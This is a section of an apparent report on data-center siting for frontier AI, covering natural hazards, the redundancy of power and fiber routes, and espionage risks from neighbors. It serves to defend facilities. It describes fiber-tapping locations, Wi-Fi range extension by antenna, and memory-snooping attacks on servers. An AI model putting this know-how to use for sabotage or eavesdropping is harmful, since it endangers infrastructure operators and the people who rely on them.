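A building can be designed for shaking that has either a 10 percent or a 2 percent chance of being exceeded in 50 years. The 10 percent level corresponds to a 475-year earthquake, while a repeat of the 1811 and 1812 New Madrid earthquakes, the event that worries people most, has a return period of about 475 to 690 years. A building designed only for the 10 percent level could therefore be too weak for a repeat. The 2 percent level is safer, but ordinary building codes aim mainly to save lives, so an owner who wants the hall to keep running also has to secure the racks and coolant pipes.

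The remaining loss depends on how well all this works. If a repeat of the 1811 and 1812 earthquakes would destroy $6 billion of equipment, that risk adds about $9 million to $13 million to the expected annual loss. Damage elsewhere in the region could cause further losses, even if the hall survived. CUSEC, a consortium of central US states that prepares for earthquakes, says that most structures in the region were not built to withstand earthquakes. Staff might be unable to get to work, and the campus might wait weeks for power or gas.

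### Abilene and tornadoes

A tornado can destroy a building but usually damages a narrow strip of land, so a county's tornado count says little about one campus. The assessor needs to convert it. Suppose a county has an area $A$ and gets $N$ tornadoes a year, each with a track of length $L$ and width $w$. For a square site with sides of length $D$, and tracks that run parallel to one side, the approximate annual chance of a hit is

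$$p = N\,\frac{(L+D)(w+D)}{A}$$

Taylor County, which contains most of Abilene, covers about 2,400 square kilometers. If the county has one tornado a year, with a typical track 5 km long and 100 meters wide, a campus 2 km across has a 0.6 percent annual chance of a hit, or about 12 percent over 20 years. A single hall 200 meters across has a 0.065 percent annual chance, or 1.3 percent over 20 years. Many tornadoes are too weak to destroy a strong building. The tornado rate and track size used here are illustrative, and an assessor could replace them with figures from the tornado tracks that NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, has published for the years since 1950.

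Most hits on the campus would miss any given hall. A single substation that feeds every hall is as likely to be hit as one small building, but its loss could stop the whole site. Spreading out the power equipment may therefore protect the campus more than strengthening the walls of each hall.

*Taylor County*, another page from the unofficial copy, lists hail as the top hazard. Hail accounts for $19 million of the county's $54 million in expected annual losses, and it matters for a data center because so much cooling equipment stands outdoors. Winter weather is second by rating, though its expected loss is only $634,000 a year. Tornadoes are not in the top three.

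Yet in early 2026, winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling at Stargate Abilene and took several buildings offline for multiple days, Tom's Hardware reported. The outage also harmed relations between OpenAI and the developer Crusoe, according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*. The extent of the disruption isn't clear, because Tom's Hardware also reported that only two of the eight buildings were running AI work and the others were unfinished. But at $17 million a day, the completed campus would lose more than $634,000 in its first idle hour. FEMA's figure covers buildings, people and crops, but not the cost of idle chips.

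### Meta's Louisiana site and hurricanes

Meta is building its Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, northeastern Louisiana, roughly 300 km from the Gulf coast. Hurricanes lose much of their wind speed over that distance, but they can still bring heavy rain and tornadoes, and knock down power lines between the coast and the campus.

*Richland Parish* reports a score of 36.7 out of 100 on FEMA's risk index, in the "very low" category, with drought, heat waves and ice storms as the top-rated hazards. *Livingston Parish* reports a score of 94.5 for that parish, in the south of the state, with expected annual losses of $62 million from hurricanes and $76 million from river floods. This comparison is some evidence that an inland site is better, and the geography supports it.

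But Ouachita Parish, which borders Richland and contains the city of Monroe, has a score of 87.5. Its expected tornado loss is $10 million a year, while tornadoes aren't among Richland's top three hazards. The weather can't differ that much across a parish boundary. Ouachita has about eight times as many people, so a storm there can do more damage. Meta's campus will put billions of dollars of equipment in Richland, which may never be included in the index without further updates.

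An assessor could estimate the hurricane hazard from NOAA's hurricane tracks, which go back to 1851. NOAA's published return periods are for points on the coast, so for an inland site the assessor would have to count the nearby storms. Suppose ten storms had brought damaging winds within 100 km of the campus in 175 years. The chance of at least one such storm would be about 6 percent in any year and 69 percent over 20 years. Because ten is a small count, the true rate could be a third higher or lower, and early records may have missed some storms.

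That count would help the owner set a design wind speed, and the site survey would check where water collects after heavy rain. Most of the remaining loss may be downtime. A storm could cut the campus's power for several days without damaging the campus itself, so the owner should look at past outages on the transmission lines that serve the site.

### Fire, heat and cold

Hazard maps cover wildfire, but fires also start inside data centers. Texas A&M University (2026) describes its researchers' work on the growing risk of fire in buildings that hold thousands of servers and battery systems. This risk comes mostly from the equipment, so it shouldn't differ much between sites. Firefighters' response times and water supply do differ, and both can be worse at a remote campus.

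Heat risk depends on whether the hottest day exceeds the temperature that the cooling system can handle. In July 2022, temperatures in Britain passed 40°C and beat the previous record by more than 1.5 degrees. Cooling failed at Google and Oracle data centers in London, and their cloud services went down for hours, although the buildings were undamaged. A data center in Texas would probably have coped, because designers there plan for such temperatures.

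Cold weather can also make a data center overheat. In November 2025, an outage at a CyrusOne data center in Aurora, Illinois, shut down markets run by the exchange company CME for more than ten hours. CyrusOne said that staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before a freeze (*CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, Energy Connects, 2025). The cooling system then became overloaded, and the temperature rose.

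Carrier Management (2025) adds that the building was about 20 years old and some of its critical functions were not automated. The first technical problems appeared about 12 hours before the outage, according to Bloomberg Government's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). Freezing weather is routine near Chicago, so a hazard map would not have predicted this failure. An assessor should ask how the cooling system switches to winter operation and whether enough trained staff will be on site to correct mistakes.

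Drought develops slowly and matters most at sites that cool by evaporating water. First Street notes that a water shortage can limit cooling or make it more expensive. A campus needs water for decades, so the developer should check how the local utility rations it in a long drought.

### Climate projections and who sells them

A data center planned today may still be running in the 2040s, so past weather is not enough to judge its site. FEMA's free Future Risk Index projected each county's losses from coastal flooding, heat, wildfire, hurricanes and drought under different levels of greenhouse gas emissions. FEMA launched the index in December 2024 and removed it in February 2025, but a recreated version is available, according to Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker*.

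States also publish projections. The *Louisiana State Hazard Mitigation Plan Update 2024* (2024), from the state's emergency management office, GOHSEP, estimates average annual losses in 2050. The plan draws on NOAA storm data and, according to GOHSEP, population estimates for 2050. Its loss estimates therefore depend partly on where people will live, which makes them more useful for a state budget than for designing a data center. The plan also reports that places in Louisiana have averaged between 1 and 43 days a year above 95°F.

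Projections specific to data centers often come from companies with something to sell. First Street, which sells risk data, says 79 percent of global data center capacity is in markets with elevated flood, wind or wildfire risk, and 54 percent is in markets with high heat or drought risk. It counts heat risk as high at 50 days a year above 90°F, and drought risk as high at 15 consecutive weeks of drought. First Street also argues that investors underprice these risks, which may be true, but it has a commercial interest in saying so.

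First Street's rankings are a poor guide to individual sites. London, where data center cooling failed in 2022, ranks as the second-safest of 97 markets. The San Francisco Bay Area ranks as the sixth-safest because the ranking leaves out earthquakes. Northern Virginia is in the highest-risk group even though it has the world's largest concentration of data centers, so a high risk score doesn't rule out building. The report also mistakenly gives current global capacity as 114 megawatts. Abilene alone has about seven times that, so First Street must mean gigawatts.

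*Frankfurt data centers*, from the financial data company S&P Global, offers a more detailed flood projection. Its model covers 2-year to 1,000-year floods and accounts for local defenses such as levees. It assumes about 2.7°C of global warming by 2100, and hotter scenarios would bring more severe hazards. This format is closer to what a developer needs, because an engineer can use a flood depth with a stated return period to set a floor height. For heat, the developer should likewise ask for the hottest-hour temperature with a 1 or 2 percent annual chance late in the building's life, since an engineer can't size the cooling from a count of days above 90°F.

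## Tracing power and fiber routes to the site

A data center needs electricity, water and data connections from outside, and other companies own most of the equipment that delivers them. Developers often buy two of whatever matters most, such as power feeds or fiber lines, but the second helps only if a single accident can't stop both. To check this, an assessor has to trace each supply back from the building until the paths meet.

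### Following each supply outward

The assessor starts tracing at the racks. For each piece of equipment, the assessor asks what it needs to keep running, what else passes through the same place, and how long it would take to replace.

When a campus has two power feeds, the assessor first checks whether both enter the same substation, where transformers lower the voltage of the incoming transmission lines to supply the halls. If the feeds enter separate substations, the assessor follows the lines further out to see whether they meet elsewhere. The lines may leave the campus in opposite directions and then join the same corridor, the strip of land that a utility keeps clear for its towers, ten kilometers away. They may also start at the same regional substation.

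The other supplies also depend on facilities away from the site. Gas arrives through a branch off a main pipeline, which relies on compressor stations to keep the gas moving. A second gas supplier doesn't protect against a pipeline failure if both ship through the same pipeline. Cooling water comes from a pumping station, which draws on a treatment plant or a group of wells. Fiber runs through an underground duct to a carrier building, where telecommunications companies connect their networks.

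The supplies also depend on each other. Water pumps and the amplifiers on long fiber lines need electricity. In the Texas freeze of February 2021, power cuts shut down some gas facilities, which worsened the fuel shortage at power plants. A campus with both a grid connection and a gas plant could have lost both at once.

An assessor can stop tracing a supply once it reaches a point with several independent sources, such as a large regional grid. The tracing produces a list of places where one failure would stop the site, with estimates of how often each fails and how long repairs take.

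### Calculating the value of a second feed

Suppose each of two feeds is down 0.1 percent of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down 0.0001 percent of the time, which is about 32 seconds a year. But if both run through a corridor that is itself out of service for a fraction $c$ of the time, and each feed is otherwise down for a fraction $u$, the site has no power for a fraction

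$$U = c + (1-c)\,u^2$$

With $c$ at 0.01 percent, the total rises from 32 seconds to about 53 minutes a year. A third feed through the same corridor would save at most 32 seconds a year. Moving one of the two feeds to a separate corridor that has the same failure rate would cut the total to about 38 seconds.

Whether this is worth paying for depends on what an outage costs. An average of 53 minutes a year could mean one outage of nearly four days per century. At $17 million for each idle day, the estimate used earlier for a campus like Stargate Abilene, that adds only about $0.6 million to the expected annual loss. A new transmission line could easily cost more than it saves. But the calculation covers only accidents, and a saboteur might choose the corridor because both feeds use it.

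### Waiting for a transformer

Repair time matters most when the shared equipment is a large transformer, because factories build these to order. POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* cites a survey by the research firm Wood Mackenzie, which found that in the second quarter of 2025 buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer and 44 weeks for switchgear, the equipment that connects and disconnects circuits. Generator step-up transformers, which raise a power plant's voltage for transmission, took 144 weeks. POWER Magazine's *Making the connection* (2025), which summarizes the survey, reports that the wait for power transformers had fallen by about ten weeks in one quarter.

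It isn't clear how much the wait has shortened since. pv magazine (2026) reported in May that high-capacity units could take up to four years, citing PwC analysts. In September, *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (Patel, 2026) reported two-year waits for bushings, the insulated parts that carry current through a transformer's casing. The consultancy Rystad, however, sees relief as manufacturers expand and buyers turn to countries such as Turkey and South Korea, according to Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*.

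Some of the disagreement comes from people with something to sell. In *Electric grid transformer delays show no sign of easing* (McDonnell, 2026), the head of Hitachi Energy, the largest manufacturer, said delays would continue unless buyers changed their strategy. Some brokers told POWER Magazine that there is no real shortage and that the problem is how utilities buy. Average waits are of limited use to a developer because, according to National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*, waits depend on size, voltage and manufacturer. The developer should get a written delivery date for the exact unit it needs.

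A transformer that fails once a century on average and takes 128 weeks to replace is out of service about 2.4 percent of the time. Keeping a spare that workers can install in four weeks reduces that to 0.08 percent. If the transformer carried the whole campus, 128 idle weeks at $17 million a day would cost about $15 billion. A large campus normally has several transformers, so losing one should idle only part of it, but a fire in the substation could destroy more than one. The owner should therefore store the spare away from the substation.

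Buyers of American-made transformers still depend on foreign supply. E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* reports a Wood Mackenzie estimate that imports would supply 80 percent of large high-voltage transformers in the year of its study. US factories also need a special steel for transformer cores, and National Law Review reports that only one domestic company makes it.

### Grid power, on-site gas or both

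Developers generally prefer a grid connection because it is more reliable than on-site generation alone, according to RAND's *Assessing the Energy Potential of Artificial Intelligence Data Center Sites* (2026). A grid has many power plants, so losing one rarely cuts off a customer. The weak points are usually the last few lines and substations before the campus.

A gas plant on the campus removes the need for those lines but adds a pipeline. Gas is hard to store on site in useful amounts, so a break in the pipe can stop the plant within hours or less. On-site generation also doesn't always avoid the wait for transformers, since large generators may need step-up transformers, which had the longest average wait in Wood Mackenzie's survey.

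| Supply | What the site depends on | What could stop the whole site | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | The regional grid, the last transmission lines and the campus substation | Loss of a shared corridor or substation, or a regional blackout | Separate corridors and substations, and a spare transformer |
| On-site gas | The pipeline, its compressors and the generators | A break in the only pipeline | A second pipeline, or generators that can also burn stored fuel |
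| Mixed | Both of the above, and the equipment that joins them | Damage to the shared switchgear, or cold weather that interrupts both gas and grid power | Enough capacity for the full load from either source, through separate equipment |

A mixed power supply provides backup only if each source can carry the full load alone. If a 1-gigawatt campus gets 500 megawatts from each of two sources, losing either one idles half the chips. If each source is down 0.1 percent of the time, the campus would be short of power for about 17.5 hours a year, twice as long as with a single 1-gigawatt source, though it would rarely lose all power.

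KIRO 7's *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* describes plans for a 1.8-gigawatt campus at the federal site in Paducah, Kentucky, with 2 gigawatts of gas generation, 2.6 gigawatts of batteries and upgraded transmission lines. The gas plant could produce only 200 megawatts more than the campus needs, so if a generator larger than that failed, the batteries or the grid would have to make up the difference. If the gas supply failed, the campus would need all 1.8 gigawatts from the grid once the batteries ran out. That would take less than six hours if the batteries could deliver their full 2.6 gigawatts for four hours. An assessor should therefore find out whether the upgraded lines can carry the full load and whether the utility has agreed to supply it without notice.

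Sites with cheap grid power can also share a weak point. *Flexibility-Aware Framework for Efficient Planner-Initiated Siting of Data Center* (2026) used an artificial model of the Texas grid with 2,000 connection points. The researchers placed a 1-gigawatt data center at each of the 20 points with the lowest average electricity price, one at a time, and checked whether the grid could still operate safely if any one component failed (an N-1 test). The cheap points were concentrated in one part of the map, and the researchers warn that such areas can depend on the same few transmission links. Past prices also don't include the effect of adding a gigawatt of demand.

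This simulation can't identify bad locations in Texas because its grid isn't real, but it suggests that a developer should run the N-1 test before ranking sites by price. A basic N-1 test removes only one component at a time, so a site served by two lines in the same corridor could pass it.

### Fiber routes

Two fiber lines have route diversity if they share no duct, bridge or building between the campus and the wider network. Buying from two carriers doesn't guarantee this, because carriers lease fiber from each other and often use the same ducts. In July 2001 a freight train derailed and caught fire in a tunnel under Baltimore, damaging fiber cables that served several carriers.

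The developer should ask each carrier for a map of its exact route, all the way to the carrier building, and compare the maps. It should also put the route in each contract, since a carrier may later move a customer's traffic onto a different cable.

A second fiber route is cheap for a project of this size. *Optimal County-Level Siting of Data Centers in the United States* (Vabson, Za'ter et al., 2026) puts the cost of underground fiber at $40,000 to $75,000 per kilometer. At that rate, a separate 100 km trench would cost $4 million to $7.5 million, less than half of what a campus like Abilene would waste in one idle day. Land rights and river crossings could raise the price, but the second route would probably still be worth buying for any site that needs a constant connection.

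An excavator can cut a buried cable almost anywhere, but a spy has fewer convenient places to tap one. Tapping requires reaching the glass fiber, either to bend it until some light leaks out or to splice in a device that diverts part of the signal. The likely places are manholes, splice boxes, amplifier huts, bridge crossings and the carrier building. Encryption protects the contents of the traffic, but an eavesdropper can still see how much is flowing and when. A second route protects against cuts but gives a spy more places to tap.

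The effect of a fiber cut depends on what the site does. During training on a single campus, the chips exchange enormous amounts of data many times a second, but almost none of it leaves the campus. The outside connection mainly brings in training data and carries out the finished model. A 2-terabyte model takes less than three minutes to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. If the training data is already on site, a run could continue through a fiber outage of several hours.

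A serving site is useless to its customers once its connection fails, although it may not need much bandwidth. A chatbot that writes a thousand words in 10 seconds sends each user about 5 kilobits per second, so a million simultaneous users would need about 5 gigabits per second. Images and video would need far more, and latency matters little for ordinary chat.

Splitting one training run between two campuses needs the most bandwidth. If the campuses had to exchange 2 terabytes every 10 seconds, they would need 1.6 terabits per second in each direction. The signal's travel time would matter much less, since even the 12.5 milliseconds from Texas to New York is a tiny part of a 10-second step. A fiber cut would stop the joint run or force each campus to continue alone. The SL5 draft rules out such a link, so a developer that follows it can leave the link out of the comparison.

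### Public maps of the routes

A planner can do much of the early power tracing from a desk. In *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data*, Janosov (2026) used free maps of transmission lines from the US Fish and Wildlife Service, substations from the volunteer project OpenStreetMap, and power plants from the Energy Information Administration. He divided the contiguous United States into 4,348 hexagons, measured how far each was from the nearest high-voltage line, substation and large power plant, and then compared each hexagon with places that already have very large data centers.

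Janosov scored electricity and environment separately and kept the lower score, so a cool climate couldn't make up for a weak grid. One version of his method gave a national capacity of 24 to 78 gigawatts, and another gave 26 to 106.

His map is too coarse to show whether two lines share a corridor. He gives the area of each hexagon as about 25 square kilometers, but 4,348 hexagons of that size would cover little more than 1 percent of the contiguous United States, so the real area must be nearer 1,800 square kilometers. He also cautions that his power measures describe what is nearby, not how much electricity the grid could deliver. Maps like this can help a planner choose regions to investigate, but the planner then needs the utility's own diagrams.

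The original maps are detailed enough for an attacker to find the substations near a campus and see where the lines cross a road. Hiding the maps would do little to prevent this, because towers and substations are visible in satellite images.

Buried fiber is harder to map. Vabson and colleagues used open data for everything except the locations of fiber hubs, which came from *InterTubes*, a 2015 study of the US long-distance network. Planners usually have to get detailed fiber routes from the carriers, often under a confidentiality agreement. A map that combines these with the power, gas and water routes shows an attacker where to cut, so the developer should restrict access to it, as with the building's security plans.

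### What siting models include

In March 2026 RAND published a framework for judging how much power a site could get by 2030. It has five categories, which RAND describes in a later summary:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Energy supply | Generation on or near the site, and access to existing power lines |
| Energy system | Planned grid capacity, reliability and connection times |
| Supporting inputs | Land, water, workers and construction costs |
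| Environmental considerations | Cooling needs, air quality limits and natural disasters |
| Governance and community | Regulation, electricity affordability and local opposition |

RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) applied the framework to 22 locations: 17 Department of Energy sites, two private sites and three retired or retiring power plants. It found that most had moderate potential. The highest-ranked were Stargate and the Pantex nuclear weapons plant, both in Texas, and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* later reused the categories alongside a cost model of 31 sites.

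The category descriptions include reliability and natural disasters but not espionage or sabotage, which is reasonable for a tool that RAND presents as a way to screen sites for energy. A highly ranked site can probably get a lot of power, but the developer still has to check whether it all arrives through one corridor.

Optimization models go further and search for the cheapest location. Vabson and colleagues compared 3,066 US counties for a 200-megawatt data center. In simplified form, the cost they minimize is

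$$\text{cost} = \rho\,(G + N + S) + R + W$$

where $G$ is the construction cost of on-site generation and storage, $N$ is the cost of new power lines and fiber, $S$ is the cost of the substation, $R$ is running costs and $W$ is a penalty for using scarce water. The factor $\rho$ turns a construction cost into a yearly payment, which is about 5.7 percent of the total at the 20 years and 1.2 percent interest they assume. They found lower costs in the South and East. But the full published formula appears to add one year of construction payments to 20 years of running costs. If the researchers calculated it that way, the model makes remote counties look too cheap, because it undercounts the lines they need.

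The fiber cost in this model is the distance to hubs in major cities multiplied by a price per kilometer. A county with one possible route therefore scores the same as a county with three at the same distance. The model also omits land prices, wages and natural hazards, which are left to future work.

Vabson and colleagues compare their model with four earlier ones, using columns for grid expansion, on-site energy, storage, fiber, water, labor, natural hazards, land and climate, but none for security. The county factors listed in RAND's *Optimizing Data Center Siting* also omit security. They include broadband, defined as upload speeds above 100 megabits per second. At that threshold, a 2-terabyte model would take almost two days to send, so this factor is a poor indicator of whether a county has suitable fiber.

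Two models come closer to measuring security of supply. *Moving bits instead of watts* includes gas networks and power-system reliability, and can choose between grid supply and self-generation in each location. *Flexibility-Aware Framework* uses "security" in the power engineer's sense of a grid that keeps working after a component fails. The paper says users could add non-electrical factors as gates or scores.

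Route diversity would be fairly easy to add to a county model. A modeler could require two fiber routes and two power routes that share no segment, and include the cost of all four in each county's total. Threats such as a hostile neighbor are harder to express as a cost per kilometer, so a developer should treat them as pass/fail criteria. The developer also needs to check individual plots, since one plot may be beside two separate corridors while another in the same county depends on a single line.

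## Assessing what hostile intelligence services could do from nearby

A site with two power corridors and two fiber routes can still be next to a building that a foreign intelligence service can use for close access. Close access means spying or tampering that needs people or equipment near the target. It is riskier for the service than hacking from another country, because police can arrest a team that is nearby, so a service has little reason to try it while remote hacking works. Good network security can therefore make close access more likely. If a developer keeps its weights on a network with no outside connection, as the SL5 draft requires, a spy may have to get near the building or recruit somebody who works there.

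### Two attacks on Wi-Fi

In April 2018, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, prepared to break into the network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. They parked a car full of electronic equipment at the hotel next door, according to Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'* (2018). Their target was the organization's Wi-Fi, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2018). Dutch military intelligence stopped them on April 13, and the Netherlands expelled all four.

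DutchNews.nl (2018) reported that data on a laptop suggested it had already been used in Lausanne, Switzerland, to hack the World Anti-Doping Agency. The GRU could apparently move its equipment between targets without buying property. The team needed only a parking space, so a check of who owned the land around the watchdog's offices would probably have missed the operation.

Distance gives only limited protection against this method. Suppose an ordinary laptop can use a Wi-Fi network from 100 meters away in the open. In free space, an antenna that adds $G$ decibels in the right direction increases the range from $d$ to

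$$d' = d \times 10^{G/20}$$

With a 20-decibel antenna, which fits in a car, an eavesdropper can pick up Wi-Fi from 1 km away instead of 100 meters. A wall that weakens the signal by 20 decibels cuts the range back to 100 meters, so one good wall can protect as well as an extra 900 meters of distance. Using cables instead of Wi-Fi removes the problem.

Russian hackers later got the same kind of access without sending anyone. In *The Nearest Neighbor Attack*, Koessel, Adair and Lancaster (2024) describe an intrusion that their security company, Volexity, investigated at a Washington, D.C., organization that worked on Ukraine. The intrusion happened around the time of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. According to SC Media's *Neighboring Wi-Fi networks exploited in APT28 attack*, the hackers had guessed passwords but couldn't use them over the internet because the organization also required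 a second proof of identity. They broke into other organizations nearby until they found a device within range of the victim's Wi-Fi, which they could join with the passwords alone.

That device was in a building across the street, according to GBHackers, and TechSpot reports that the hackers may have passed through as many as three networks on the way. Volexity, quoted by SecurityWeek, said the method has the benefits of being near the target without the risk of arrest. The neighboring organizations were victims too, so investigating their owners would have found nothing suspicious.

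Both attacks targeted office networks, and neither shows that a spy could reach a training cluster this way. The SL5 draft bans wireless devices around the most sensitive machines. But a campus may also have wireless sensors on its outdoor cooling units, tablets in the guardhouse and Wi-Fi in the construction trailers. The developer should check whether any of these connects to the systems that control power, cooling or doors.

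### Signals, cables, deliveries and staff

TEMPEST measures guard against an old form of eavesdropping. During the Second World War, Bell Labs engineers tried it from a building about 25 meters from a US Army communications center in Manhattan. They recovered roughly three-quarters of the text its cipher machines were handling, according to a history declassified by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Peter Wright, a former MI5 officer, wrote in his memoir *Spycatcher* that British intelligence read French diplomatic messages in the early 1960s by picking up traces of the unencrypted text on the London embassy's telegraph cable.

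Emissions from a data center's equipment would usually leak data too slowly for stealing model weights. At one bit per second, 2 terabytes of weights would take about 500,000 years. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only about four minutes, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights could then read them. Emissions matter most within tens or hundreds of meters, so a wide buffer of land helps, but shielding also works against a device planted inside the fence.

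Spies can tap a cable from some distance away. In the 1950s the CIA and MI6 dug a tunnel about 450 meters long from the American sector of Berlin and tapped Soviet military telephone lines for about eleven months. Encryption is the main defense wherever the tap is, but site choice can help protect the last stretch of cable, since an owner who controls the land it runs through can inspect the route and put alarms on the manholes.

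Someone in a rented room with a clear view of the gate can record license plates, shift changes and deliveries, perhaps from a kilometer away with a good lens. A spy can use the delivery schedule to choose which shipment to tamper with. An NSA document from 2010, published by the journalist Glenn Greenwald in 2014, describes how the agency intercepted network equipment in transit, added hidden devices and sent the packages on. The Soviet Union put listening devices into concrete sections that workers made off-site for a new US embassy in Moscow. Hiding the gate behind a hill makes watching harder, but an enclosed loading bay and careful inspection of deliveries are more useful, since the tampering may happen hundreds of kilometers away.

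Intelligence services don't need a nearby base to approach an employee either. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer whom a US jury convicted in 2021, tried to recruit a GE Aviation engineer through an invitation to give a talk in China. Moving the campus would do little to prevent that kind of approach, so vetting and support for staff are the main defense.

### China's planned embassy in London

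An embassy is permanent, whereas the hotel car park in The Hague was useful for only a few days. The host country's police also can't enter an embassy without permission. In 2018 China bought Royal Mint Court, beside the Tower of London, for a new embassy. Telecommunications cables run close to or under the site, and The Irish Times' *UK approves China plan for its largest embassy in Europe* (2026) reported concerns that the cables are essential to Britain's financial sector.

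The government approved the plan on January 20, 2026. In the housing ministry's decision letter (MHCLG, 2026), the housing secretary said planning law did not let him weigh general security concerns about China as the occupant, but he could consider risks specific to the site, including the cables. He found that neither the building work nor lawful use of the embassy would interfere with them. He gave significant weight to the fact that no department responsible for national security had objected because of the cables, and noted that their owner had not raised the matter. He added that the foreign secretary had powers to respond if China did anything unlawful there.

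The heads of two British intelligence agencies, GCHQ and MI5, wrote in *China Embassy at Royal Mint Court* (Keast-Butler and McCallum, 2026) that nobody could realistically eliminate every risk, but that a package of protective measures dealt acceptably with the security issues, "including cabling". They also expected clear security advantages from China replacing its seven diplomatic sites in London with one. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, told Parliament that the government had increased the resilience of the cables, but wouldn't explain how.

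The opposition's home affairs spokesman, replying to Jarvis, cited plans in a newspaper that showed 208 secret rooms and a hidden chamber one meter from the cables. He objected that mitigation removes only part of the risk and that nobody can know what China's technology will be able to do later. The plans don't prove that China intends to tap anything. But the agencies' evidence is secret, so outsiders can't check whether the protection is good enough.

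The planning file was also a poor guide to the risk. The home secretary had approved the protective measures, at public expense, on November 19, 2025, but the housing secretary didn't know about them when he relied on the lack of objections two months later. Residents challenged him on this point, and the judges who heard the case in April ruled that the law did not require him to consider the measures (Dingemans and Lieven, 2026). A data center developer should be careful about treating a lack of objections in a planning file as evidence that a neighbor is harmless.

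On July 31 the same judges dismissed the rest of the challenge. The High Court's *Royal Mint Court Residents’ Association v Secretary of State for Housing* (2026) explains that the court examined whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was wise. Leigh Day's *Campaigners plan to take challenge against Chinese super-embassy to Court of Appeal* (2026) reports that the residents then said they would ask the Court of Appeal for permission to appeal.

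In December the British government summoned China's ambassador over allegations that embassy guards had used electroshock devices during clashes at Royal Mint Court and at the current embassy. UA.News' *China rejects British criticism over incidents near embassy* reports that China refused to waive diplomatic immunity, so police closed both investigations pending new evidence. The incidents were unrelated to the cables, but they show how little the police can do if embassy staff are suspects.

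A private developer in the cable owner's position would be worse off than the British government. It couldn't negotiate with China about the building, and it might never learn what the intelligence agencies knew. Where possible, a developer should avoid a plot where its cables pass beside an embassy or a site that a foreign government has bought for one. If an embassy opens there later, the developer can mainly encrypt its traffic or reroute the cables.

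### Tenants in the same building

In colocation, several companies rent space for their servers in one data center and share its power and cooling, which puts neighbors closer together than in any of these cases. Shah, a former US Commerce Department official, and Feldman, a law student and former government AI engineer, argue in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (2026) that an American company could be training its best models one rack away from a Chinese tenant. A tenant or technician with regular access could plant a device nearby or swap a component for an altered one. Shah and Feldman add that flaws in shared software or cooling systems could let one tenant disrupt another.

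Colocation reportedly accounts for more than 90 percent of public data centers, but only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. The share of capacity is the better guide to where frontier models are, because a campus that draws hundreds of megawatts often has a single computing customer. Another tenant's equipment is therefore less likely to be in the next rack at a large training site than at a small serving site abroad, where a developer may rent whatever space is available.

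The usual protection is a cage, a locked metal enclosure around one tenant's racks. It keeps other tenants from touching the equipment, but an ordinary cage does little to block radio signals or stop a maintenance contractor who has a key. Encryption protects weights in storage and on cables between machines. Weights are harder to protect while a model is running, because the chips have to decrypt them before using them.

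Some processors also encrypt their memory, but this protection is weaker against someone who can open the server. In October 2025, university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000 to watch the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from systems that Intel and AMD had designed to protect data from the server's operator. A technician with time alone at an open server might be able to do this, but a neighbor on the other side of a cage couldn't.

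Shah and Feldman don't name a case of anyone stealing model weights through a shared building, and no such theft is publicly known. This is some reason to doubt that intelligence services would use this method, since hacking or recruiting an insider may be easier. But it offers limited reassurance, because few state operations become public.

A shared hall is therefore a bad place for a model that needs SL5 protection, whoever the other tenants are. The walled enclosure in the SL5 draft would rule out most shared halls anyway. For a public model at SL3, a locked cage could be acceptable if the developer's own staff supervise every repair and check replacement parts. Shah and Feldman say landlords rarely advertise who else is on the floor, so the developer should ask for a tenant list before signing and for notice of any changes to it.

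### Surveying 1, 5 and 25 kilometers

The survey should measure distances from the fence, because a 1 km radius from the center of a large campus may barely reach its edge. For a square campus 2 km on each side, the land within 1 km of the fence covers about 11 square kilometers. This grows to about 120 square kilometers within 5 km and about 2,200 within 25 km. An assessor can visit every building within 1 km, but has to search the 25 km area for a few specific kinds of place.

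These three distances are rules of thumb. The first covers most direct observation and radio reception, the second covers nearby cable routes and places to stay, and the third includes many places where staff live and deliveries stop.

| Distance from the fence | What to look for | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 km | Every occupied building, and any other tenants in the data center itself | Identify the occupants, and ask the landlord for notice of changes |
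| Up to 1 km | Rooms, roofs and parking spaces with a view of the gates or loading bays | Move the gate, block the view or enclose the bay |
| Up to 1 km | The campus's own wireless signals that reach the fence | Remove the transmitters or reduce their range |
| Up to 5 km | Manholes, splice boxes and bridges on the fiber routes | Inspect them with the carrier, and fit alarms where possible |
| Up to 5 km | Hotels, short-term rentals and empty buildings near those routes | Include them in patrols, and tell guards what equipment to look for |
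| Up to 25 km | Embassies, consulates and land that foreign governments have bought for them | Check whether any cable passes close by, and reroute it if necessary |
| Up to 25 km | Carrier buildings, freight depots and warehouses that hold equipment for the site | Check who has access, and inspect equipment again on arrival |

The assessor should follow the fiber beyond 25 km if the carrier building is farther away. The owner also needs to repeat the survey, perhaps once a year and whenever a nearby property changes hands.

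Nationality is a poor substitute for evidence that a government controls a neighbor. Suppose 2,000 people from one country live within 25 km, and two of them work for its intelligence service. Treating all 2,000 as suspects produces 1,998 false leads. It also misses an officer with a different passport, or a local who takes the service's money. In Washington, the hackers used neighbors who didn't know they were involved.

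A company's legal obligations are a better reason for concern. Shah and Feldman point out that China's intelligence laws bind a Chinese tenant, so Beijing could demand its help. That is a good reason to ask who owns the tenant and who can give it orders, but it isn't evidence that the tenant is spying. It is even less reason to suspect an engineer who was born in China and works for an American firm. Stronger evidence would include a state shareholder, government-appointed managers, military funding, or years of rent payments without any visible business.

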